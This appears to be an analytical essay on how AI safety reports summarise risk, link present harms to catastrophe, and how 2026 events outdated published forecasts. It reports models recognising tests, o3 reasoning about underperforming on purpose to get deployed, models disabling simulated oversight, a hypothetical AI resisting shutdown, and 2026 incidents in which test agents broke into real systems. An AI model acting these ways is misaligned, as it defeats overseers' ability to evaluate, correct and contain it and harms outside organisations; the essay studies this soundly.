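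A 2019 study by Lauren Howe and colleagues is closer to the AI case because it used predictions. Americans who read a forecast of sea-level rise with both a best and a worst case trusted the scientists more than those who read a single figure. Giving only the worst case did not raise trust. The gain from giving both cases disappeared when the text added that nobody could work out the full effects because storm surges are unpredictable. Warnings about AI catastrophe often give only a worst case, and much of the uncertainty is similarly impossible to quantify. Reports should still admit what nobody can quantify. The study suggests that doing so would cancel the trust gained by giving a range, but would not reduce trust below the level for a single figure.

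### From the full section to the headline

Bengio and colleagues found that AI models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. This matters for loss of control because a model that behaves differently in tests could have a dangerous ability that nobody discovers until after release. In one test, the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model included the question of whether to do badly on purpose to get deployed.

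The full section qualifies this finding. AI systems at the time could not cause a loss of control. The worrying behaviour had appeared in rudimentary forms in particular laboratory settings, where it usually failed or was detected. Experts disagreed about the danger, and the evidence was too limited to determine "whether and how" these early signs would develop into a real risk.

The executive summary covers loss of control in three sentences. It keeps the finding about tests and the most important qualification, that current systems lack the necessary capabilities. It leaves out the experts' disagreement and the fact that the behaviour usually failed or got caught. But it also leaves out the possibility of human extinction, so the omissions don't all make it more alarming than the section.

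The press release of 3 February 2026, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), omits loss of control. It mentions that "some models" can tell a test from real use and behave differently in each, but presents this as a difficulty for safety testing. A journalist who read only this release would not learn that the finding bears on whether people could lose control of AI, or that the systems of the time were not capable of causing that. Two days later, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report reissued the release with details added at the end.

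Journalists who went beyond the release included some of what it left out. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* put the finding under the heading "AI systems are getting better at undermining oversight". The heading fairly describes one of the section's main points, but readers who only skim the headings will miss the qualification, in the last paragraph under it, that AI agents cannot yet act on their own for long enough for loss of control to occur.

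Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) had a neutral headline and kept the main qualification, but it reported that there was not enough evidence to determine "when or how" AI systems would become capable of causing a loss of control. The original has "whether and how", so the article implied that they eventually would, which the report had left open. The article also attributed the risk of undetected dangerous capabilities to AI agents acting autonomously, while the executive summary attributes it to models recognising tests and finding loopholes in them.

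The table shows what survived in each version.

| Point in the full section | Executive summary | Press release, 3 February | Irish Examiner | Computer Weekly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models can recognise tests | Yes | Yes, for "some models" | Yes | No |
| Current systems cannot cause loss of control | Yes | No | In the text, not the heading | Yes |
| The behaviour usually fails or gets caught | No | No | No | No |
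| Experts disagree about the likelihood | No | No | No | No |

Headlines about the report as a whole could be blunter. The headline of heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) continued with "Existing AI safety practices are insufficient". Bengio and colleagues describe significant weaknesses in current safeguards, but in a passage that Computer Weekly quotes, they call it "unclear" whether those safeguards will work well enough on more capable systems.

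These few articles about one report can't show how often journalists drop qualifications. They do suggest that journalists are more likely to keep a qualification if it is short and part of the statement of the finding. The Irish Examiner included one for another risk in its heading "AI is not yet capable of fully autonomous cyber-attacks". Bengio and colleagues do the same in the sub-heading "Models have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms in laboratory settings". Anyone who copies that sub-heading into a summary also tells readers that the mechanisms were simulated and that this happened in a laboratory.

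Summaries can omit the date of the evidence just as easily. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025, but neither news article mentions this. An official who read either article in the autumn of 2026 would have read that AI could "not yet" cause a loss of control, without learning that the evidence predated the Hugging Face breach.

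## Can present harms and future catastrophes be presented as one causal process?

Most reports give fraud, bias and loss of control separate entries. Some researchers argue that present harms could help bring about a catastrophe. If they are right, a report could describe both as parts of one process, which would make it harder for readers to dismiss either as a different subject. But a causal account needs evidence for every step, and so far only some of the steps have any.

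### Two ways to join them

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argued that today's AI could make other catastrophes more likely without causing one itself. They took the term "existential risk factor" from the philosopher Toby Ord. An existential risk threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or, for example, a permanent collapse of civilisation. A risk factor makes such an outcome more likely or leaves people less able to respond to it. The usual example is a war between great powers. Humanity might well survive it, but the countries fighting could build or use far worse weapons.

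Their diagram has arrows from current AI to its effects on society, and from those effects to catastrophes. Along one path, rivalry over AI between two nuclear powers makes a first strike more likely. Along another, developers racing each other neglect safety, and they are still neglecting it when they build a system with human-level abilities. AI-powered surveillance could also help a repressive regime stay in power indefinitely.

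Tension between states affects five of the six sources of catastrophe in the diagram, while surveillance affects only one. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen therefore suggest that tension between states deserves more research, but they call such conclusions highly uncertain. The arrows have no numbers, so one strong effect could matter more than five weak ones. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also chose to say little about AI's benefits, such as helping people respond to these dangers. The diagram therefore can't show whether AI raises or lowers the total risk.

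*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that AI's present harms could together cause a societal collapse. It distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones. In a decisive catastrophe, one extremely capable system does the damage suddenly. The standard example is a superintelligent AI told to make as many paperclips as possible. It seizes factories and power grids to make more, and resists shutdown because it can't make any while switched off. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms weaken institutions over years, until a shock that society could once have absorbed causes a collapse with no recovery.

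Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and democracies spy on their citizens much as dictatorships do. Attackers then use AI to cut off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

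The trigger is a weak point in this story. A simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too, so readers can't tell how much the earlier harms contributed. A smaller shock would have illustrated the theory better.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity and replies that today's world is far more interconnected. COVID-19, for example, began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. This strongly supports the claim that damage can spread quickly, but economies recovered, so it gives little reason to think the damage would be permanent. The same connections also helped countries share research and vaccines.

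Another objection is that nobody could keep track of so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh responds that this complexity is realistic, and proposes better monitoring and computer simulations. But the paper does not specify how much accumulated damage would be too much. Until someone proposes a threshold, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory.

### One chain, link by link

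Suppose a report says that AI-generated fakes will weaken public trust, that people will therefore ignore health advice in the next pandemic, and that this could lead to an existential catastrophe. How much of this is known?

AI-generated fakes can fool people. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, people mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. It is less clear how far fakes spread. On evidence to late 2025, only about 1% of flagged misleading content on social media was labelled as AI-generated. The true share could be higher, since detection tools miss many fakes. But distributing a fake often costs more than making it, so cheaper fakes may not reach many more people.

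Some evidence also suggests that fakes reduce trust. *Face Deepfakes* (2025), a research review, describes a study by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick in which seeing a deepfake lowered people's trust in news even if it did not completely mislead them. People can also start to doubt genuine material. When the Princess of Wales announced her cancer diagnosis in a video in March 2024, conspiracy theories about deepfakes spread on social media. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on Sudan, warns of the same problem and notes that there is little research on fragile states, where trust in institutions is already limited.

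However, trust in news is different from trust in health officials, and a drop in trust after seeing one video may not last. Less trust is also not always harmful, because someone who doubts every video is harder to fool with a fake cure.

The step from low trust to a poor response is plausible, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue for it from experience and do not measure it. They point out that quarantines, masks and vaccination depend on public cooperation, and that misinformation and conspiracy theories about vaccines spread widely during COVID-19. They also say that successful disinformation campaigns had relied mainly on "cheap fakes", which are crude manipulations that don't need advanced AI. If crude fakes were enough, synthetic media may add little. AI could instead have contributed through the systems that choose what people see on social media. COVID-19 is therefore better evidence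 for a causal chain that starts with those systems than for one that starts with deepfakes.

The last step, from a poor response to an existential catastrophe, is conjecture. Suppose a pandemic would kill 10 million people if everyone trusted health officials, and distrust raises the toll to 12 million. If synthetic media caused 5% of that distrust, and deaths rose in proportion to distrust, it would cause 100,000 deaths. Those deaths would be well worth preventing, but they would not threaten humanity's survival. A report could make a strong case for action without the last step, and would be more credible.

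Bengio and colleagues are similarly cautious. They mention that harms to individuals could accumulate across economic, political and social systems until they cross a threshold, but call this "highly speculative" and say that researchers lack methods to measure it. Their caution is notable because Bucknall led a chapter of their report and Kasirzadeh belonged to its writing group.

### Losing control quickly or slowly

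The choice of causal story can also determine which section a finding goes in. In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues distinguish two kinds of loss of control. In the active kind, AI systems undermine human oversight, for example by deceiving their testers. In the passive kind, people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer have real control, even if no system resists them. The section on loss of control covers only the active kind, while the section on human autonomy covers part of the passive kind.

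Most of the evidence in the autonomy section is about people. Three months after one group of clinicians began using AI support, their ability to detect tumours without it had fallen by 6%. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

The right place for the study of clinicians depends on what their loss of skill might lead to. It is a present-day harm to patients if the concern is that clinicians will miss tumours when the system is down, but an early sign of passive loss of control if the concern is that hospitals will eventually be unable to tell when AI is wrong. Putting the study in the chapter on loss of control would make that risk look better documented, even though a fall in one medical skill is not evidence of whether an AI system would try to evade oversight.

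Separating the two kinds of risk also has a drawback, because they can reinforce each other. A misaligned system is harder to catch if the people checking its work have lost the skill or habit of checking. Bengio and colleagues report the argument that weaker decision-making skills could make people worse at overseeing AI in critical sectors, but they put it in the autonomy section. An official who reads only about loss of control will learn much less about inattentive reviewers than about deceptive models. A cross-reference in the main text of each section would help more than a footnote.

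### Agreeing on a measure without agreeing on the story

A report may not need a single causal story to justify a policy, because people can back the same measure for different reasons. Stix and Maas call this an "incompletely theorized agreement" and recommend it when a practical problem is urgent and the deeper disagreement is unlikely to end soon. Their examples include the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which countries could adopt without sharing a philosophy of rights.

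Policies against AI-enabled disinformation are another of their examples. One person may support them to protect the next election, and another because a society that can't agree on facts would handle future dangers badly. A report can give both reasons without claiming that one harm leads to the other.

The table applies the idea to three measures that they did not examine in detail.

| Measure | Reason based on present harms | Reason based on catastrophe | Where agreement could end |
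|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Shows how common fraud and sexual deepfakes are | Collects near misses, such as an AI agent breaking out of a test | Which incidents are serious enough to report |
| Independent evaluation | Lets outsiders check a model for bias | Lets outsiders check a model for dangerous capabilities | Which tests come first |
| Liability | Compensates victims and deters careless companies | Gives companies a financial reason to prevent disasters | What to do about damage that no company could pay for |

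Incident reporting does best, as long as both victims and developers can report. Victims know about fraud and sexual deepfakes, but often only the developer knows about a near miss during a test.

People who worry about present harms and people who worry about future catastrophes can support the same rules on giving independent evaluators access to models and on publishing the results. They may still disagree about when to test. Tests before release can show that a model gives biased answers or explains how to make a weapon, but they can't show whether people will become emotionally dependent on it after months of use.

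Liability is the measure least suited to catastrophic and accumulative harms. A fraud victim can sue, but nobody could sue after human extinction, and even a much smaller disaster could cost more than the company responsible is worth. Responsibility for accumulative harm is also hard to divide. If thousands of fakes made with a dozen companies' tools gradually reduced public trust, a court would struggle to decide how much of the loss each company caused. People worried about catastrophe can still support liability, but they would also need measures that apply before harm occurs, such as safety requirements before release.

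Stix and Maas acknowledge three weaknesses in such agreements. An agreement may break down as AI changes, because nobody has worked out how far it extends. It may also end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. And the two sides may agree only on something vague, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development". A certification scheme with named safety tests would require companies to act, but it is much harder to agree on.

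A measure against one danger can make another worse. Kasirzadeh argues that decisive risk calls for centralised control similar to the rules on nuclear weapons, while accumulative risk calls for many bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find. Strict central control could leave advanced AI in the hands of a few governments and companies, and enforcing it could require more surveillance. In the 2040 story, concentrated power and surveillance are both among the harms that lead to collapse. Kasirzadeh suggests combining central oversight of the most advanced AI with monitoring of each sector, which is sensible but doesn't remove this conflict.

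The dispute over whether anyone should be able to download powerful models doesn't divide people neatly by time horizon either. Restricting downloads could make both biological attacks and sexual deepfakes harder, because users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. But it could make it harder for outside researchers to study models' biases, and for countries without large AI companies to adapt models to their own languages. People can't settle this dispute through an agreement that leaves their reasons unexamined, because they have to decide which of these effects matters most.

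### Objections and replies

A single story can make a future catastrophe seem as credible as the documented harms that precede it. In Kasirzadeh's story, the passages on surveillance and deepfakes cite real cases and research, but the final collapse has no comparable support. Readers who recognise the beginning may trust the ending too. A campaigner can also make almost any present harm seem urgent by putting it at the start of a chain that ends in extinction. Stating the evidence for each step helps, though a summary may well omit it.

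A more serious objection is that a report can end up treating present harms as mere warning signs instead of wrongs to the people they affect. If deepfakes matter because they weaken public trust, a fake video of a president matters far more than a sexual image of a schoolgirl that her classmates pass around. Yet one study that Bengio and colleagues cite estimated that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic. A causal account based on public trust would therefore cover little about most deepfakes or the people in them. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen avoid this problem in principle by describing the added risk as coming on top of the harm AI already does. A report can follow them by assessing the harm to victims first and discussing any wider effects separately.

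People can accept much the same causal explanation of AI risk and still disagree about what to do first. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, quote one critic, the law professor Ryan Calo, who replied that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by accelerating existing trends such as inequality and unreliable information. This is close to the accumulative view, but Calo concluded that people should focus on problems that are "actually happening".

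The remedies may also differ, and a single story could hide this. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, noted in 2023 that different groups are best placed to deal with different AI risks. An article in Lawfare replied that serious harms of both kinds require oversight at every stage, from design to changes after release, and that many steps against present harms are also first steps towards regulating more advanced systems. This is convincing for general powers, such as inspecting a model, but less so for help to individual victims, since taking down an image quickly does little to prepare anyone for a more capable AI.

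Sætra and Danaher argue that ordinary risk management can handle such differences. Competent managers at a chemical company would work to prevent spills now and also prepare for a future in which its carbon-intensive business may not survive. The effort should be proportionate to each risk, and the responses should fit together. A company that recognises a risk can still tolerate it, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. This is a good answer to critics who fear that merely listing extinction in a report will divert resources to it.

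They illustrate the approach with a chart of likelihood against impact. They place extinction caused by runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact, and bias at very high likelihood but lower potential impact. They stress that these positions are tentative, and experts' estimates of extinction risk differ so much that no position would satisfy everyone. But the chart shows where people disagree. It also avoids the problems of a single causal story, because it plots each risk separately and nobody has to claim that bias leads to extinction. However, it can't show one risk making another worse, even where there is good evidence for it.

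A chart can't resolve objections to any discussion of extinction. Sætra and Danaher distinguish between evaluating a risk and the politics of talking about it, and some of the strongest objections are political. Emily Bender, for instance, argued that people focused on extinction were "not natural allies" of those concerned with present harms. Sætra and Danaher doubt that such critics would fill in a chart with the other side. They think there is a chance, perhaps a slim one, that these critics would cooperate in the way Stix and Maas propose, on a few specific measures such as audits of algorithms.

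## How have published scenarios compared with events?

Most published AI scenarios end in 2030 or later, so nobody can yet say which is most accurate. But they also had to include statements about what AI could already do and how fast it was improving, and several of those statements were out of date by December 2026. The table compares five statements with what happened next.

| Statement | Evidence up to | Claim | What followed |
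|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, quoted by Bengio and colleagues | Before December 2025 | Even odds that AI scores 75% on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2030 | 88% on three of the benchmark's four tiers by spring 2026 |
| Trend, quoted by Bengio and colleagues | Before December 2025 | The software tasks AI completes 80% of the time double in length every seven months, reaching several hours by 2027 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
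| "Progress stalls", by Hobbs and colleagues | October 2025 | In mid-2030 AI completes four-hour software tasks half the time | 12 hours in February 2026, up to 27 hours in November |
| Slow Burn, by the Government Office for Science | Published June 2026 | In 2030 AI is still limited at producing novel insights | AI proofs of major open problems in October and November 2026 |
| Risk statement by Bengio and colleagues | Before December 2025 | Current systems lack the capabilities to cause loss of control | Between July and September 2026, developers disclosed that models had entered real systems during tests |

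Early comparisons mostly cover claims about measurable AI abilities, because those are the quickest to check. Claims about jobs or public trust may take years to test.

### A mathematics forecast

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test AI models. When it launched in December 2024, the best models solved about 2% of the problems, and people generally felt that scores would stay below 5% for years, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026).

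Bengio and colleagues took their forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of 339 experts, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The experts gave even odds of a 55% score by 2027 and a 75% score by 2030. In July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that the top score had risen from 19% in January 2025 to 88%.

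The forecast and the result may not cover exactly the same problems. The forecast was for "undergraduate-level" problems, while the 88% is for Tiers 1 to 3, about 300 problems ranging from advanced undergraduate to beginning graduate level. If the forecasters meant only the easier ones, AI probably did at least as well on those, so it passed 75% either way. Neither figure covers Tier 4, a harder set that Epoch AI added later, so quoting the 88% as a score for all of FrontierMath overstates what AI could do. In May 2026, a system built on one of Google's models solved 23 of 48 Tier 4 problems (48%), according to *AI co-mathematician* (2026).

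AI passed the panel's 2030 median about four years early. One result above a median doesn't show that a panel forecasts badly, since half of all results should land there, but this error fits a pattern of underestimating AI progress. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, both experts and superforecasters gave low odds to AI winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, which it later did. The 2025 panel also gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. AI did so in November 2026, when it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859.

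It is less clear what such results imply about catastrophe. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks, so fast progress is some evidence for their view. But someone who believes benchmarks capture little of what people do can expect very high scores and still think human-level AI is decades away.

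### Task lengths and success rates

METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that an AI model can complete at a given success rate, such as 50% or 80%. As Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, researchers time human experts on tasks that last from a few seconds to many hours. They then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and find the length at which it reaches the given rate.

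The choice of success rate makes a large difference. In February 2026, METR estimated 14.5 hours at a 50% success rate and about one hour at 80% for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. A report that compares a 50% figure with an earlier 80% figure will therefore show a large improvement even if AI hasn't changed.

Bengio and colleagues reported that AI could complete 30-minute tasks 80% of the time, and that this task length had doubled about every seven months for six years. In May 2026, about five months after their report's evidence cut-off, METR reported a length of 3.1 hours on the same measure. That is about six times as long, an increase that would take 18 months at the seven-month rate. Part of the increase may come from a change in the test. METR explained in its *February 2026 progress report* that it needed longer tasks because most of those behind its original estimates took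 people eight hours or less.

In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours at a 50% success rate on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about 2.5 hours at the same success rate for the best systems of 2025. Doubling every 3.6 months increases task length tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3 times for a seven-month doubling.

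Some of this acceleration was visible earlier. A chart in the UN panel's July report shows time horizons doubling every 6.6 months before October 2024 and every 4.6 months after it. The Government Office for Science wrote in June that task lengths were doubling about every seven months, although its own figures, 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, imply a doubling roughly every three months. A long-run average is a poor guide when the trend has recently steepened, but extrapolating from only the most recent period is risky too. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027, but as of November it had not slowed.

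The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the estimates of human time could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour estimate could then become anything from 12 to 62 hours.

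Time horizons also overstate what AI can do in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR's November tests included some that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the acceleration in AI capabilities is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can easily train models on the result.

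### Scenarios in which progress slows

The OECD's "progress stalls" scenario, published in February 2026, gives AI a task horizon of only four hours in mid-2030. By the Government Office for Science's figure, AI had already reached 12 hours in the month the scenario was published. Progress could still stall, but it would now stall at a much higher level than the scenario describes, so officials planning for a plateau need a new description of it.

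AI may soon overtake the next scenario, "progress slows", which gives a horizon of two days for mid-2030. Hobbs and colleagues appear to count 24-hour days, so two days would be 48 hours. I infer this because a two-hour horizon that doubles every seven months reaches a little over 500 hours by mid-2030, which is close to their 24 days for "progress continues". At METR's latest rate, AI would go from 27 hours to 48 in about three months.

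Advances in mathematics are further evidence against the slow scenarios. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). OpenAI also released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that day. The conjecture concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

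In "progress stalls", AI can do some university-level mathematics but struggles with novel problems. That was no longer true by October. Slow Burn is harder to judge. The Government Office for Science wrote that AI in this scenario would outperform experts in fields where a computer can check the answer, and its glossary includes parts of mathematics among them. But it also wrote that AI would "remain limited at producing novel insights", and it defined the lowest score on its capability scale as AI that "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". A new construction that settles a famous conjecture seems to conflict with both statements. Other parts of the description still hold. For example, METR's judgment tests suggest that AI still has difficulty with open-ended tasks.

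Open Frontier has the same level of AI capability as Slow Burn, so the proofs made part of two of the five scenarios out of date within four months of publication. In both, the office had expected progress to continue until 2028 and then slow down, but it allowed for very little progress before then.

The fast end of the range is harder to judge. METR estimated in November that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, and plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considered this several months ahead of the story in *AI 2027*. Yet Naam calculated that task lengths extrapolated from the same story were more than 100 times those inside OpenAI and Google. Both could be right, because a company can improve its models quickly while they still fail at long, messy projects. A scenario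 with many dated details can be early on some and late on others, so calling the whole story "on track" isn't very informative.

### What the British office changed

The Government Office for Science had already raised the lower end of its range of scenarios. Annex C of its 2026 report matches each scenario with the most similar one from 2023. Slow Burn replaced the 2023 scenario AI Disappoints because the office now thought AI "unlikely to conclusively disappoint". Even without major advances, companies could find new ways to build products from existing models.

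The office also lowered the adoption score in Slow Burn from 2 to 1, which it considered the lowest plausible level for 2030. In Transformation Economy it raised adoption from 3 to 5, since AI could hardly displace so many workers unless most firms used it. This change fixed the scenario's logic and had little to do with events. In Open Frontier, formerly AI Wild West, the office cut capability from 3 to 1 to show a slowdown.

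The office's scale starts from the present, so the cut doesn't mean that it expected weaker AI. Someone who compared only the scores in the two sets could wrongly conclude that officials had become less impressed with AI. Annex C is useful mainly because it gives written reasons for the changes. It also mistakenly lists Slow Burn's score for access as 2, when the scenario itself has 3.

### "Current systems" and the summer's incidents

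Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. According to CNN and *The Indian Express*, Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. The agents that breached Hugging Face were under evaluation at OpenAI.

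These incidents don't contradict what Bengio and colleagues wrote. Their statement covered systems that existed before December 2025, and some of the models involved came later. The companies also described intrusions that had ended, and these don't meet the report's definition of loss of control. Breaking into a server requires much less capability than operating alone for months while people try to shut the system down. A model that classifies its situation as a simulation may also behave differently from one that classifies it as a real attack on strangers.

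But the incidents did make some of the evidence behind the statement out of date. Bengio and colleagues could say that the worrying behaviour had mostly appeared in laboratories and had usually failed or been caught. By September, models had succeeded against real organisations. Anthropic's cases also combined the three factors that Bengio identified in the Hugging Face breach, with the configuration mistake providing the opportunity. An official who read in February that AI "lacks the capabilities" might reasonably, but mistakenly, have put off checking how well companies isolate their tests.

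The UN panel, by contrast, wrote in its July report that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom to act, and that existing oversight can't manage this adequately. The incidents didn't contradict this claim, but no single event could, so it is less useful than a dated statement of what AI can't yet do.

Scenarios can understate present risks too. Slow Burn gives agents that delete emails or documents as its examples of AI acting unexpectedly in 2030. Within three months of its publication, companies were disclosing much more serious behaviour by AI. What counted as a present-day harm rather than a future risk had changed while both the February and June reports were still current.

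### When capability arrives before its effects

Better AI doesn't immediately bring the social changes that scenarios describe. The Government Office for Science reported that only about one in four British firms used AI in 2026, and that fewer than a third of employees in those firms did. Bengio and colleagues noted that medical AI which matches doctors in research settings often needs three to five more years for approval, integration and training. The UN panel pointed out that electricity reached factories decades before it clearly raised productivity, because owners first had to redesign the factories around electric motors.

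The effects on jobs also vary by country. The UN panel cited a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages.

A government in late 2026 could therefore face AI more capable than Slow Burn describes, in an economy that still looked rather like Slow Burn's. The British set has no scenario for this combination, because every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of 4 or 5. The office acknowledged only in its list of limitations that capable AI might coexist with low adoption, for example because of legal or cultural barriers.

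Although Slow Burn is partly outdated, an employment ministry could still learn from its labour market, in which AI mostly reduces junior hiring. A cybersecurity agency shouldn't rely on the scenario's account of what AI can do. The health department's decision to plan only for highly capable AI looks better after October, but the department would still need to consider hospitals that are slow to adopt AI.

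### Keeping a report current

The easiest remedy is to state when the evidence ends, as Bengio et al. and Hobbs et al. did. The Government Office for Science instead dated individual figures, such as the 12-hour time horizon. Someone copying a figure into a briefing is more likely to keep the date if it is next to the figure, whereas a cut-off date in the introduction is easy to miss.

Interim publications can correct a report's substance. Bengio's team issued two shorter "key updates" in October and November 2025, between its first and second full editions. The UN panel promised updates through the year and thematic briefs on new developments. Its September brief on the Hugging Face breach came two months after its main report, which is fast for an international body. But the July report stays in circulation, and an official who downloads only that report won't see the correction unless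 the panel adds a notice to it.

Forecasters can repeat a question to show how far opinion has moved. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to update forecasts from the summer of 2025. Replacing a whole scenario set takes much longer. British officials wrote their first set in 2023, it became public in April 2025, and the update followed in June 2026.

The office tried to make the update last by describing outcomes in 2030 instead of following individual models, but Slow Burn still dated quickly. The OECD's scenarios dated just as quickly, though this was easier to notice because they gave task lengths, and anyone could compare four hours with METR's latest figure. Whether AI is still "limited at producing novel insights", as in Slow Burn, is more open to dispute. Authors could make such checks easier by naming, for each scenario, an observation that would make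 them withdraw or rewrite it. For Slow Burn, an AI proof of a famous open problem would have been a natural choice.
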